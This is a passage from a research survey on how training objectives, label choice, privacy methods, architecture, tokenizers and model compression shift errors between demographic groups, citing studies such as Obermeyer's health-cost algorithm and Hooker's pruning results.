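There is a mathematical reason why rebalancing and robust losses so often agree. Słowik and Bottou (2021), in *Algorithmic Bias and Data Bias*, set it out as a contribution to the quarrel between the data side and the algorithm side. At a solution that is best for the worst-off group, no small change to the model can help all of the tied worst-off groups at once. Their gradients, the directions in which the loss on each group rises fastest, must therefore cancel under some set of weights λ_g:

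Σ λ_g ∇L_g = 0.

Training on a dataset with the groups in those proportions would not change the model, because the average loss has zero slope at that point. In the example with a hundred people and squared loss, the proportions are half and half. Conversely, a solution found by training on any mixture of the groups also solves some robust problem, once the developer subtracts a suitable constant from each group's loss.

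Weighting the examples does not always lead to the robust solution. Sagawa and colleagues constructed a case with two examples in which no weighting does. The case requires a loss with several separate minima, which neural networks can have. Słowik and Bottou reply that large networks are unlikely to encounter such a case, and that the usual robust training algorithms couldn't find the robust solution there anyway.

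LeCun could argue from this result that almost any repair to the loss has an equivalent repair to the data. Hooker could argue that choosing a dataset's proportions means deciding how much error each group should bear. The data alone don't determine the right proportions, which also depend on the loss and the model, and finding them generally requires solving the robust problem first. If the original 90-to-10 split accurately reflects the population, it is also odd to call it a fault in the data. The smaller group's errors count for little because the objective averages the loss over all examples.

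Minimizing the worst-group loss is not automatically fair either. Słowik and Bottou imagine a group whose pictures come from bad cameras. Its loss will stay high whatever the model does, so group DRO will optimize almost exclusively for that group, improving its results slightly while making everyone else's nearly as bad. They advise developers to first train a separate model on each group to find the lowest loss r_g achievable for that group, and then to minimize max_g (L_g − r_g). If r_g is unacceptably high for some group, a robust loss will not help, and the developer needs better data or a better model for that group.

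Work since 2025 has made group DRO look less exceptional. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) reports better worst-group accuracy from weighting individual examples, with fewer group labels. *Contextures* (2025) cites a large study in which reweighting did no better than minimizing the average loss on most real datasets, once researchers had tuned the average-loss training properly. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) does find fairly steady gains from group DRO across datasets, though other correction methods gained more. In one of its artificial tests, the ordinary model misclassified nearly all minority examples, while group DRO got about half of them right but lost some accuracy on the majority.

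The gains also depend on how developers define the groups. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) found that, with both group DRO and resampling, some ways of dividing the same data improved worst-group accuracy while others lowered it below that of the uncorrected model. Reducing the loss doesn't always improve task performance. *STaR-DRO* (2026) found that standard DRO reduced the average group loss in fine-tuning but lowered the model's two task scores by 2.11 and 1.35 points, while a steadier way of adjusting the weights raised both by 1.13 points.

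Rebalancing has a similar limit. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025) reports that a group's share of the training data sometimes made no difference to the model's performance on that group and sometimes was crucial. It links this variation to how well the model's internal representation separates the groups. The newer results therefore reduce the effect that researchers first attributed to the loss, but they do not support the idea that a group's share of the data alone determines the disparity.

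### Predicting cost instead of illness

A loss measures how far a prediction is from a target, and someone has to choose the target. The health-care algorithm from the previous section scored patients by how much their care was likely to cost. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients of one hospital. The hospital automatically flagged patients with the top 3 percent of scores for extra care. At that cutoff, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8.

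The algorithm predicted cost well, and its predictions favored neither group. Black patients with a median score went on to cost $5,147 a year, and white patients with the same score cost $4,995. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year. To explain this gap, Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers that come with poverty, and to distrust and unequal treatment in the health system.

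They then ran the retraining test, with three new models that differed only in the target. These are the shares of Black patients among the top 3 percent:

| Target | Black share of the highest-risk group |
|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% |

Changing the target from cost to illness nearly doubled the share and only slightly worsened results on other measures. The patients the cost model ranked highest accounted for 16.5 percent of all spending, compared with 12.1 percent for those the illness model ranked highest.

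The same paper's better-known figures, 17.7 and 46.5 percent, come from a simulation that involved no retraining. They are the Black share of the original algorithm's top group before and after the researchers replaced healthier white patients with sicker Black patients from below the cutoff, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The difference measures how far the algorithm was from ranking people by illness, and none of the new targets in the retraining experiment closed the whole gap.

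The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and counted 48,772 more active chronic conditions among Black patients than among white patients with the same scores. Changing only the target, to one that combined cost and health, reduced the excess by 84 percent, to 7,758. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, a later study, suggests that developers can identify the less biased target using a sample of only 1,024 patients.

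Writers disagree about how to classify this fault. Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that "we must change the data we feed the algorithm," meaning the labels. *Auditing fairness in clinical AI systems using provenance-based simulation* likewise treats the case as evidence that training data can be a source of bias. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* classifies it under "model definition and design."

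The first classification, a data fault, is formally right because labels count as training data under the definitions used here. But the term usually suggests records that are wrong or too few, and this hospital's cost records were accurate and sufficient. Adding millions more patients with cost labels would only have taught the model to predict cost more precisely, and Obermeyer and colleagues note that predicting cost accurately necessarily meant being biased about health. The disparity came from choosing cost as the label. The data did not force that choice, since the same hospital's records also included the number of chronic conditions.

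### Privacy, stopping time and the order of examples

A developer can keep the same examples, target and loss and still change who bears the errors by changing the training procedure. The clearest case is differentially private training, one of Hooker's examples. In ordinary training, each example's gradient g determines how that example changes the weights. Private training shortens any gradient longer than a limit S, multiplying it by min(1, S / ‖g‖), and then adds random noise to the sum of the gradients.

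In *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019) trained models on handwritten digits with and without differential privacy, after cutting the number of 8s from 5,851 to 500. Ordinary training reached 97 percent accuracy on the 8s and 99 percent on the 2s. Differentially private training on the same images reached 77 and 98 percent, which widened the gap from 2 points to 21.

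Accuracy falls more on rare examples because the model has not learned them yet, so their gradients are larger and clipping shrinks them more. Early in ordinary training, the average gradient for the 8s had a length of 12, while those for common digits were below 3. Clipping to a length of 1 cuts a gradient of length 12 to a twelfth of its size and one of length 3 to a third. A batch of 256 images also contains only two or three 8s, so the added noise easily outweighs their contribution. Clipping without noise still left accuracy on the 8s at 93 percent, so most of the loss came from combining clipping with noise.

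The same researchers trained a model to classify gender on 29,500 lighter-skinned and 500 darker-skinned faces, and private training reduced accuracy more for the darker-skinned faces. But group size is not the only factor. Reptiles were also fairly rare in their wildlife photographs, and the private model still recognized them well.

Recent work supports but also qualifies the finding. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) mathematically derives the disparity from clipping, imbalance in the data, and differences in the strength of the groups' features. *Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping* (2025) uses a clipping limit that adjusts during training but cannot fall below a floor, and reports significantly better accuracy on the worst-performing class. According to research discussed in *Private and Fair Machine Learning*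 (2025), the disparity arises mainly when developers reuse settings that suited a non-private model. That can't fully explain the disparity on the digits, because Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov chose the learning rate that worked best for the private model.

Stopping time can shift errors just as sharply. Sagawa and colleagues trained with the average loss and found that stopping early, rather than continuing until the network had fitted the data, lowered worst-group accuracy from 41.1 to 25.0 percent on CelebA and from 60.0 to 6.7 percent on Waterbirds. Average accuracy on CelebA moved only from 94.8 to 94.6 percent, so a developer watching the average would hardly have noticed. Dombrowski, Prenner and Kainz (2024), in *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis*, cite evidence that networks learn difficult and underrepresented features later in training, which is a likely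 reason for the drop.

With the worst-group loss, early stopping had the opposite effect and raised accuracy on CelebA's worst group from 41.1 to 88.3 percent. No stopping time is fair in itself, because the same one can hurt or help the same people depending on the objective. Even under a single loss, one stopping time may not suit all examples. On an artificial dataset from *Revisiting Tabular Deep Regression* (2026), the model did relatively better on noisy examples early in training and on cleaner ones later.

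Some of the variation in disparities is due to chance. In *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023) traced it mainly to the order of the training examples. They trained a small network 50 times to predict income from census records and measured the gap between men and women in true and false positive rates. The gap varied little when they changed only the network's starting weights. When they changed only the order of the examples, it varied about as much as when they changed both. The model's overall performance varied much less than the gap. They attribute the variation in the gap to underrepresented groups, whose predictions are the least stable, so the imbalance in the data allows the gap to vary and the order of the examples determines the result.

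Small differences between single runs may only reflect the choice of seed. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) studied speech language models and estimated that, in its main comparison, two single runs would have to differ by 0.30 on a normalized measure of the gap to exceed the spread between seeds. This estimate is rough because it rests on six runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that changing the fine-tuning seed moved accuracy about twice as much as the sampling error that researchers usually report, though the study did not look at groups. The 46-point effect on CelebA is far too large to be noise of this kind, but differences of two or three points between group DRO and rebalancing could be, and Idrissi and colleagues treat most of them as ties.

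The order of examples can also be a deliberate choice. Ganesh and colleagues found that a model's most recent updates largely determine the gap between groups, regardless of earlier training. By arranging the examples for one final pass through the data, they could raise or lower a group's accuracy with little effect on overall performance. A developer could use this to shrink a disparity about as well as existing correction methods do, and an attacker could use it to widen one without adding, removing or relabeling any examples, even in a model trained with such a correction.

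## Do architecture and model size change who bears the errors?

Some models' predictions link groups with labels more strongly than their training data does, which researchers call bias amplification. They measure it as the rate at which the model pairs a group with a label, minus the rate in the training data. If a model only passed on the flaws in its data, the difference would be about zero.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, measured how much a model amplified gender imbalances in its training data, using photographs of people doing things such as cooking or driving. Women were the cooks in 66 percent of the training pictures of cooking. On new pictures, the model named a woman as the cook 84 percent of the time, so the amplification was 0.84 − 0.66 = 0.18. For serving, the men's share fell from 40 percent in the training data to 12 percent in the predictions.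 Both cases are well above the average amplification of 0.05 over all activities, and fewer than half of the activities showed any amplification.

As in the earlier example with cats and dogs, a model can amplify an imbalance in its data by always giving the most likely answer. If it can't make out the cook's gender in half of the pictures and answers "woman" for all of those, it will answer "woman" for roughly 83 percent of all the pictures. An objective that rewards accuracy favors this policy, which is correct for about 66 percent of the unclear pictures. Answering "woman" at random 66 percent of the time would be correct for 0.66² + 0.34², or 55 percent, of them. On this account, the network's design matters because it affects how many pictures are unclear to the model.

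Zhao and colleagues used one model for each task, so their results show that predictions can be more skewed than the data, but not which design choice causes the extra skew.

### The same pictures in larger and smaller networks

Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, varied the network. They took a standard collection of small photographs in 100 categories, assigned half of the categories at random to a positive class and half to a negative one, and created two artificial groups by inverting some of the pictures. They inverted a share ½ − ε of the positive pictures and ½ + ε of the negative ones. At ε = 0.3, for example, 20 percent of the inverted pictures are positive. If a network calls only 15 percent of them positive, and errs equally in the other direction on the remaining pictures, the amplification is 0.05. (This measure compares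 the rates of a class within each group, whereas Zhao and colleagues compared the shares of men and women within each activity.)

The team then varied either the number of layers, from 8 to 110, or their width, and kept everything else the same, training 20 models at each setting. Amplification was high in the smallest networks, fell as they grew, and rose again in the largest. Varying the penalty on large weights, which also limits what a network can fit, produced the same V shape.

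Hall and colleagues suggest a separate reason for each side of the V. A small network has difficulty recognizing the objects, so it relies on inversion, which is easier to detect. A large network can recognize both, and uses inversion to become more confident in its answers. Accuracy kept rising with depth and width, so choosing the most accurate network would not have meant choosing the one that amplified bias least.

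This is good evidence that architecture matters, because the pictures, loss and training settings stayed the same while depth or width changed. However, the same settings may suit some sizes better than others. Amplification also depended on the data. When ε was zero, no network amplified anything, since there was no link between group and class to strengthen. Amplification was lower with very small and very large training sets than with those in between, perhaps because a network with very few examples does not learn the link.

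The effect also depended on whether the group was easier to recognize than the class. When Hall and colleagues swapped the two, so that the network had to detect inversion and the objects defined the groups, its predictions early in training were less skewed than the data. With real photographs, a developer usually can't control which is easier to recognize.

### Groups that are harder for the network

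A model can perform worse on one group even when group and label are uncorrelated in the training data. Bell and Sagun (2022), in *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, attribute this disparity to simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn simple patterns before complex ones. If one group's images are simpler to classify, training may improve results for that group at the other's expense, even when both groups have the same number of examples.

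To measure this, Bell and Sagun first train a separate model on each group and record the gap in accuracy, d̃. They then train one model on both groups and record the new gap, d. The amplification factor is

k = d / d̃.

Suppose separate models reach 95 percent accuracy on one group and 85 percent on the other, while a joint model reaches 94 and 82. The gap has grown from 10 points to 12, so k is 1.2.

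Each of the 30 test tasks joined an easy pair of categories to a hard one. One task joined flowers and aquatic mammals, which a network called ResNet-18 told apart almost perfectly, to medium-sized mammals and carnivores, which it often confused. Over the 30 tasks, ResNet-18 had a factor of 1.19 (± 0.12). LeNet, a much older and simpler network, had a factor of 0.84, so joint training narrowed its gaps. This doesn't make LeNet fairer, because it and the other simple models had poor accuracy overall, and a model that does badly on every group may have only a small gap.

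Widening ResNet-18's layers brought the factor down almost to 1. Stopping training early made it worse, since the factor peaked at around 1.2 early on. The ranking of category pairs from easy to hard also differed between networks, though any two rankings partly agreed. Difficulty therefore seems to depend partly on the pictures and partly on the network.

Bell and Sagun repeated the experiment with FairFace, a set of face photos labeled with each person's apparent age and race. They gave each racial category the same number of photos and the same mix of ages, then trained ResNet-18 to estimate age. The model was least accurate on faces labeled Black. The gap between this group and nearly every other was larger than predicted from models trained on each group separately, while the gaps for faces labeled white were smaller than predicted.

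Even when the groups have equal numbers of photographs, one group's may be more poorly lit, or annotators may judge its members' ages less reliably. Such flaws could explain a gap between separately trained models, but they less easily explain why joint training widened it. The joint model is also trained on more examples than either separate one, which complicates the comparison. Bell and Sagun doubt that this explains the widening, because in their first experiment the separate models were more accurate on average despite having less data.

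Balanced data had not prevented the disparity. Adding more faces labeled Black, until that group was about 1.6 times as large as each of the others, reduced it. Showing the existing faces in that group twice as often also helped, but less. A developer could not have known which group to favor without first training the model, because that depended partly on the network.

### Why studies of model size disagree

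In 2020 and 2021, two teams reached seemingly opposite conclusions about model size. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) trained networks of different widths on the hair-color task from the previous section, in which blond men are the rare group. They divided the loss on each example by its group's share of the data, so that all groups counted equally. The narrowest network misclassified 25.6 percent of new pictures from its worst group. Networks wide enough to fit every training picture misclassified more than 60 percent, although their average error was lower.

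Their explanation is that once a network is large enough to memorize the blond men in the training data, many solutions fit the data perfectly, and training tends to find one that requires little memorizing.

In their simulation, a shortcut gave the right answer for 90 percent of 3,000 examples, so a model that relied on it had to memorize the other 300. The researchers also supplied a genuine signal that worked for every group but was much noisier. Even the best use of that signal would misclassify about 16 percent of examples, leaving roughly 480 to memorize, more than the shortcut does. If the groups were equal in size, the shortcut would leave 1,500 to memorize, far more than the genuine signal. Consistent with this, when the groups were equal, the large models in the simulation had lower worst-group error than all the small ones.

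The team proved a version of this for a simple linear model. When such a model can fit every example, training leads to the solution with the smallest weights w. If n is the number of examples and n_min the number that contradict the shortcut, then

- a solution exists that uses the shortcut and has ‖w‖² ≤ a + b·n_min,
- every solution that ignores the shortcut has ‖w‖² ≥ c·n,

where a, b and c do not depend on the number of examples. When n_min is a small enough fraction of n, the shortcut gives smaller weights. Making each group count equally in the loss does not help here, because it leaves the smallest-weight solution unchanged.

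Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, found that increasing model size did not reduce accuracy on the worst group and sometimes improved it. They varied the depth and width of several image networks and of BERT, an early language model. In networks pretrained on other data, worst-group accuracy rose steadily with size on the Waterbirds and MultiNLI tasks described earlier. Going from 18 layers to 152 cut the worst-group error on Waterbirds by about 18 percent. On CelebA, and in networks without pretraining, size made little difference.

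Pham and colleagues minimized the ordinary average loss, whereas the 2020 study used a reweighted loss. The 2020 study also tried the average loss and found high worst-group error at every size. Under the reweighted loss, small networks have an advantage over large ones because they cannot memorize the rare group and have to learn something that works for it. They do not have this advantage under the average loss. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) shows mathematically why shortcuts persist under the average loss. Relying on a shortcut can reduce the error on new data that resemble the training data, so minimizing average error does not discourage it.

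The other difference is pretraining, which adds a second dataset, so an improvement that appears only in large pretrained networks is a joint effect of size and data. In the 2020 study, changing the data could also reverse the effect of size. When Sagawa and colleagues discarded photographs until every group in CelebA had the same number, larger networks did better on the worst group. One of them had an error of 15.1 percent on that group, compared with 25.6 percent for the small network trained on all the photographs.

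Both studies isolate the effect of model size fairly well, and together they show that any general rule about that effect has to specify the loss and the balance of the data. Neither tested models close to the size of current language models, so neither settles Betker's claim that design stops mattering in models with enough weights and training.

### Searching for a fairer network

Networks of similar size can also differ in architecture. For *Rethinking Bias Mitigation* (2022), Dooley, Dickerson and colleagues trained 29 architectures to recognize faces, in 355 runs on gender-balanced subsets of the CelebA and VGGFace2 datasets. They gave each photograph a rank, which is the number of pictures of other people that the network treated as more similar to it than another picture of the same person. Their main measure of disparity is the difference between the average ranks for men and women.

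The most accurate networks were not reliably the fairest. Among runs with reasonably low error, the correlation between error and disparity was only 0.11 on CelebA and 0.29 on VGGFace2.

The researchers then used a program to search 729 variations of the repeating block in one of the best designs, the dual path network, for low error and low disparity. On VGGFace2, the resulting network had 3.66 percent error and a disparity of 0.23. The original design had 3.56 percent error and a disparity of 0.27, so the search reduced disparity slightly but made the network a little less accurate. On CelebA, the best new network had 3.22 percent error and a disparity of 1.96, compared with 11.30 percent and 4.6 for ArcFace, a standard method.

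Dooley and colleagues' experiments do not isolate architecture well enough to support their conclusion that biases are inherent to architectures. Both the search and the survey of 29 architectures also varied the loss, the optimizer and the learning rate, and some of the standard networks gave quite different results with different random seeds. The paper also cites earlier evidence that untrained face-recognition networks show much the same bias as trained ones. That would rule out training as the only source of bias, but the photographs could still contribute, because men's may differ from women's in ways that affect even an untrained network's results.

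A less prominent result in the paper is more informative about how data and design combine. One existing method for reducing disparities deliberately mislabels some training pictures of the group that the model serves better. The researchers applied it to ArcFace and to three networks from their CelebA search, which they named by number:

| Network | Disparity with original labels | Disparity with some labels changed |
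|---|---|---|
| 000 | 2.18 | 0.03 |
| 010 | 2.27 | 5.46 |
| 680 | 1.96 | 4.50 |
| ArcFace | 4.6 | 2.70 |

The same kind of change to the data raised the error of all four networks, but it almost removed the disparity in one and more than doubled it in two others. Networks 000 and 010 differ in only one of the three operations in their repeating block, although their training settings may differ too.

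### Position in a text

In language models, researchers can derive a bias from the architecture before looking at any data. These models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all of them are transformers, networks in which each layer updates a token's internal representation by mixing in information from other tokens, a process called attention. In most of them, a causal mask lets each token draw only on itself and earlier tokens, because the model's task is to predict what comes next.

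Consider a text of three tokens, and suppose that each one draws equally on everything it is allowed to see. After one layer, the last token contains equal shares of all three. In the second layer it draws on representations that are already mixtures. The first token's representation still contains only itself, and the second token's is half made of the first. The last token's representation therefore has these shares:

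| Layers | From first token | From second token | From third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 2 | 61.1% | 27.8% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 78.7% | 17.6% | 3.7% |

*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that, in a network made only of such attention layers, the first token's share approaches 100 percent as the number of layers grows. This happens even if the attention is unequal. Full transformers have other parts that counteract this effect, including position signals that favor nearby tokens.

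Wu and colleagues also trained small networks to find which of eight labeled items matched a query and give its label. In the training data, the matching item was equally likely to be in any position, so the experiment isolates the effect of architecture unusually well. The networks were better at finding the match when it was near the beginning, and adding layers strengthened this bias.

Large language models tend to find information at the beginning and end of a long text more easily than information in the middle. Wu and colleagues reproduced this "lost in the middle" pattern only when the answer in the training data was always in the first or last position, and they infer that the data contribute to it.

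In *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026), Chowdhury attributes more of the pattern to design. He measured how strongly each position in a text influences the output of two language-model architectures, Qwen2 and GPT-2, before any training. The beginning and end already had the most influence. He derives this from the causal mask together with residual connections, which carry a token's own representation forward unchanged. A fully trained Qwen2 had the same broad shape. His findings are compatible with those of Wu and colleagues, because influence on the output differs from success in finding an answer, and training may strengthen or weaken the connection between them. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) also derives a position bias from the mask, the residual connections and the position signals. Its predictions closely match the measured influence of each token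 across 30 combinations of models and datasets. But Chowdhury objects that the theory relies on quantities measured in trained models, so it can't fully separate the design from what the models learned.

A position bias can lead a model to treat people unequally. If a recruiter pastes twenty applications into a prompt in alphabetical order, the model may make less use of those in the middle. As with the Toronto school lists, nothing in the applications would be wrong.

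### The price of a language

A language model can also treat groups differently because of its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens before the network processes it. Developers usually build a tokenizer by starting with single characters or bytes and repeatedly merging the most common adjacent pair in a collection of text until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. If most of the collection is English, common English words become single tokens, while words in languages that are rarer in the collection stay split into several tokens.

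Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages*, found that the same text can take up to 15 times as many tokens in one language as in another. Researchers call the ratio of a language's token count to English's the tokenization premium. *Inherited Weights* (2026) explains that at a premium of 2, a text costs twice as much wherever customers pay by the token and takes up twice as much of the model's limited input space. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports a premium of 19 for Shan, a language of Myanmar, with the tokenizer of GPT-2 and GPT-3.

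A low premium doesn't always mean that a tokenizer handles a language well. The same study found that the tokenizer of a multilingual version of BERT used fewer than half as many tokens for Shan as for English. One possible reason is that, as *Inherited Weights* describes, a tokenizer that doesn't cover a script replaces long stretches of text with a single "unknown" token. This lowers the token count, but the content of the text never reaches the model.

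Tokenizers combine architecture and training data. The vocabulary size and the rules for splitting text belong to the architecture because they are part of how the model reads its input, while the text that determines the merges is training data. Researchers can change the architectural choices or the text separately in a retraining test.

In *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities*, Arnett and Bergen (2025) built about 7,000 tokenizers for 97 languages, each trained on a single language. Premiums, the extra tokens some languages need to encode the same content, still varied widely when the amount of training text, its content and the vocabulary size were the same. Premiums depended on vocabulary size and on the rule for splitting text before merging begins, which usually stops tokens from crossing spaces. Similarity between the training and test text had no effect. Choosing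 a suitable vocabulary size for each language, or allowing tokens to cross spaces, significantly reduced the differences between languages.

This is strong evidence that design contributes to the premium. A language's share of the training text may still matter in commercial models, because their tokenizers cover many languages with one vocabulary. Each merge that goes to English leaves less room for Hindi, and the mix of languages in the text determines which merges come first. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o tokenizer needs far fewer tokens for Hindi than GPT-4's. Its vocabulary is also about twice as large, so the improvement could come from more Hindi in the text, more room for Hindi words, or both.

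## What does compressing a trained model do to disparities?

Developers usually compress a trained model by pruning or quantization.

Pruning removes weights from a network. The simplest form, magnitude pruning, sets a chosen share of the weights to zero, such as the 90 percent with the smallest absolute values. A weight near zero usually contributes little, but its contribution also depends on the input it multiplies, which the method does not take into account. A weight of 0.02 adds 0.02 to a sum when its input is 1, but it adds 1 when its input is 50, and inputs that large may occur only in a few unusual photographs. Many developers keep training the network as they prune it so that the remaining weights can make up for the missing ones.

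Quantization keeps every weight but stores it less precisely. It divides the range of a small group of weights into evenly spaced levels and rounds each weight to the nearest level. Three bits allow eight levels, so if the weights in a group run from −0.7 to 0.7, the levels are 0.2 apart and a weight of 0.24 becomes 0.3. With 8 bits there are 256 levels, and the same weight changes by less than 0.003. Outliers make rounding less accurate because they widen the range. If the group ran from −7 to 7, the eight levels would be 2 apart, and 0.24 would become 1.

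### A nearly clean test

The comparisons of network size in the previous section required training a new network for each size. Compression can start from a trained model, so the models before and after compression share the same original training data, objective and random seed. If the compressed model has a disparity that the original lacked, the compression step must have caused it. The data may still influence which group is worse off, because they shaped the weights.

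Some compression methods use additional data or change the training, which makes the test less clean. Many quantization programs run a small sample of text, called calibration data, through the model to find the rounding that disturbs its outputs least. This text could favor some groups. *UniComp* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026) found that calibrating with reasoning tasks improved the reasoning of pruned models by up to 50 percent, so the choice of sample can matter a lot. Pruning during training changes the training procedure. Distillation, which trains a small student model on a large teacher's outputs, changes both the procedure and the training data.

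### Blond men in pruned networks

In *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020) trained a ResNet-18 network to recognize blond hair in the CelebA photographs. Blond men made up 0.85 percent of the training set, and blond people not labeled male made up 14 percent. The researchers pruned between 30 and 99 percent of the weights during training, and separately quantized trained networks to 8 bits. They trained 30 networks at each level of compression to rule out chance as the cause of any differences.

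Overall accuracy fell from 94.73 percent to 94.07 with 90 percent of the weights gone, and to 93.39 with 95 percent gone. Quantization to 8 bits left it at 94.65. These are the error rates before and after 95 percent pruning:

| | Men | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Non-blond people labeled blond | 0.93% → 1.39% | 4.12% → 4.39% |
| Blond people missed | 62.65% → 67.92% | 19.09% → 26.78% |
| All errors | 2.37% → 2.95% | 7.15% → 8.92% |

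Hooker and colleagues emphasize the first row, where the error rate rose by 50 percent for men and 6 percent for everyone else. They connect this to the scarcity of blond men in the training data. But the men in that row are not blond. Blond men are in the second row, where the error rate rose by 5 points for men and 8 points for everyone else.

Counting correct answers instead of errors reverses the order again. The networks recognized 37 percent of blond men before pruning and 32 percent afterward, a relative loss of about a seventh. For other blond people, recognition fell from 81 to 73 percent, a relative loss of about a tenth. Total errors rose by about a quarter in both groups. So whether pruning hurt the rarest group most depends on the measure.

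The results for age are clearer. The overall error rate rose from 5.73 to 7.78 percent for older people and from 5.17 to 6.23 percent for younger people. Both kinds of error also rose more for older people, in percentage points and in relative terms.

Average accuracy can also hide changes in the predictions for individual photographs. After 30 percent pruning, it was very slightly higher than before, at 94.75 percent, but the majority prediction of the 30 networks had changed on 555 photographs. Some borderline predictions would probably differ between any two sets of 30 networks, but at heavier pruning, rare attributes were disproportionately common in the photographs whose majority prediction changed.

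The pruning method also affects disparities. Iofinova, Peste and Alistarh (2023), in *Bias in Pruned Vision Models*, also used CelebA, but they trained for longer and ranked weights across the whole network, whereas the 2020 study pruned each layer separately. Their networks predicted all 40 of the dataset's attributes at once. Average accuracy rose from 90.4 percent with no pruning to 91.5 percent with 98 percent of the weights removed. Bias amplification hardly grew until more than 90 percent of the weights were pruned, and grew markedly only above 95 percent.

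Pruning had very little effect on bias amplification in networks trained to predict a single attribute, as Hooker and colleagues' were, but those networks amplified bias more to begin with. For the label "oval face," the amplification linked to gender was 0.15 before pruning, compared with 0.04 in the network that predicted all 40 attributes. The two studies used different measures of bias, so they do not directly contradict each other, but the later one shows that even heavy pruning need not add much bias.

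### Why small groups are more exposed

Tran, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy*, derived a limit on how much pruning can harm a group. Let R(a) be the rise in group a's average loss, and let d be the distance that pruning moves the weights. Then

R(a) ≤ ‖g_a‖ d + ½ λ_a d² + smaller terms.

Here g_a is the gradient of the group's loss at the end of training, so its length measures how steeply the loss can change when the weights move, and λ_a measures how sharply the loss curves. Pruning more weights increases d, which raises the limit for every group and raises it fastest for groups with steep or sharply curved losses.

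Small groups tend to have steeper losses because training usually minimizes the average loss. It settles where the groups' gradients, weighted by group size, cancel. If one group makes up 90 percent of the data and another 10 percent, with gradients g₁ and g₂, then 0.9g₁ + 0.1g₂ = 0, so the smaller group's gradient is nine times as long as the larger group's. Training has stopped at a point where the small group could still gain a lot, but only at the large group's expense.

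The curvature depends partly on how close a group's members are to the decision boundary, where the model switches from one answer to the other. If a two-way classifier gives "blond" a probability p, the relevant term is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99. A small change in the weights can easily reverse a prediction made at 0.5 but will rarely reverse one made at 0.99.

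Tran and colleagues tested the theory on UTKFace, a dataset of face photographs, by training ResNet-18 to classify ethnicity. White people made up 42 percent of the data, and the model's accuracy on them held steady or rose as pruning increased. A mixed category labeled "Others" made up 7 percent. Before pruning, this group had lower accuracy and a larger gradient, and its accuracy dropped sharply as pruning increased.

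The formula gives only an upper limit, so it does not prove that compression must hurt the small group. In the two-group example, the gradients point in opposite directions, so a small shift that raises either group's loss lowers the other's. Small groups are therefore more sensitive to compression, but they could sometimes benefit from it.

Changing the objective can also reduce the disparity. Tran and colleagues removed 90 percent of a small network's weights and trained the pruned network to have similar losses across age groups. The gap between the best and worst groups fell from 13.4 to 5 points, but overall accuracy also fell, from 55.9 to 47.2 percent.

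### Stereotypes in quantized language models

Results from language models at first seemed to confirm that compression is harmful. Rath and Maliakkal (2026), in *Quantization Undoes Alignment*, gave three models 12,148 questions from BBQ, a test of social stereotypes. A typical question mentions two people from different groups and asks which did something, without giving enough information to tell. The correct answer is always "unknown."

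The researchers asked each question five times and selected those on which the original model never gave the stereotyped answer. This table shows the share of these questions that drew at least one stereotyped answer after quantization:

| Model | 8-bit | 4-bit | 3-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.5% | 3.4% | 21.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.9% | 5.6% | 17.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.1% | 2.2% | 6.0% |

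A developer could easily miss the change at 4 bits. Mistral's perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by only 2.8 percent.

Rath and Maliakkal think that quantization damages the restraint the models learned in post-training, so stereotypes from pretraining reappear. But quantization may simply make answers more random. Before quantization, the models gave stereotyped answers 17.5 percent of the time on average. Random guessing among three options would give 33 percent, so added randomness alone would raise the figure. Consistent with this, the models became less likely to stereotype on questions where they had always done so before. Randomness cannot explain everything, though, because Mistral at 3 bits gave stereotyped answers more often than random guessing would.

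A broader study, *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026), compared ten models with 50 quantized versions of them on 13 datasets and found no general shift toward more bias. Up to 21 percent of responses switched between biased and unbiased, even where the average bias score did not change significantly. Where average scores did change, they were about as likely to improve as to worsen. Quantization to 8 bits significantly changed about 2 percent of the bias scores, while the 4-bit methods changed 9 to 13 percent. Larger models were not consistently more stable.

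The original model had been uncertain about most of the responses that switched, as Tran and colleagues' account of the decision boundary would predict. On BBQ, 21 percent of the most uncertain responses changed. When Hua and colleagues used extra training to make a model less certain before quantization, more of its responses switched. The extra training may have changed other things too, so this is only suggestive evidence that uncertainty causes the switching.

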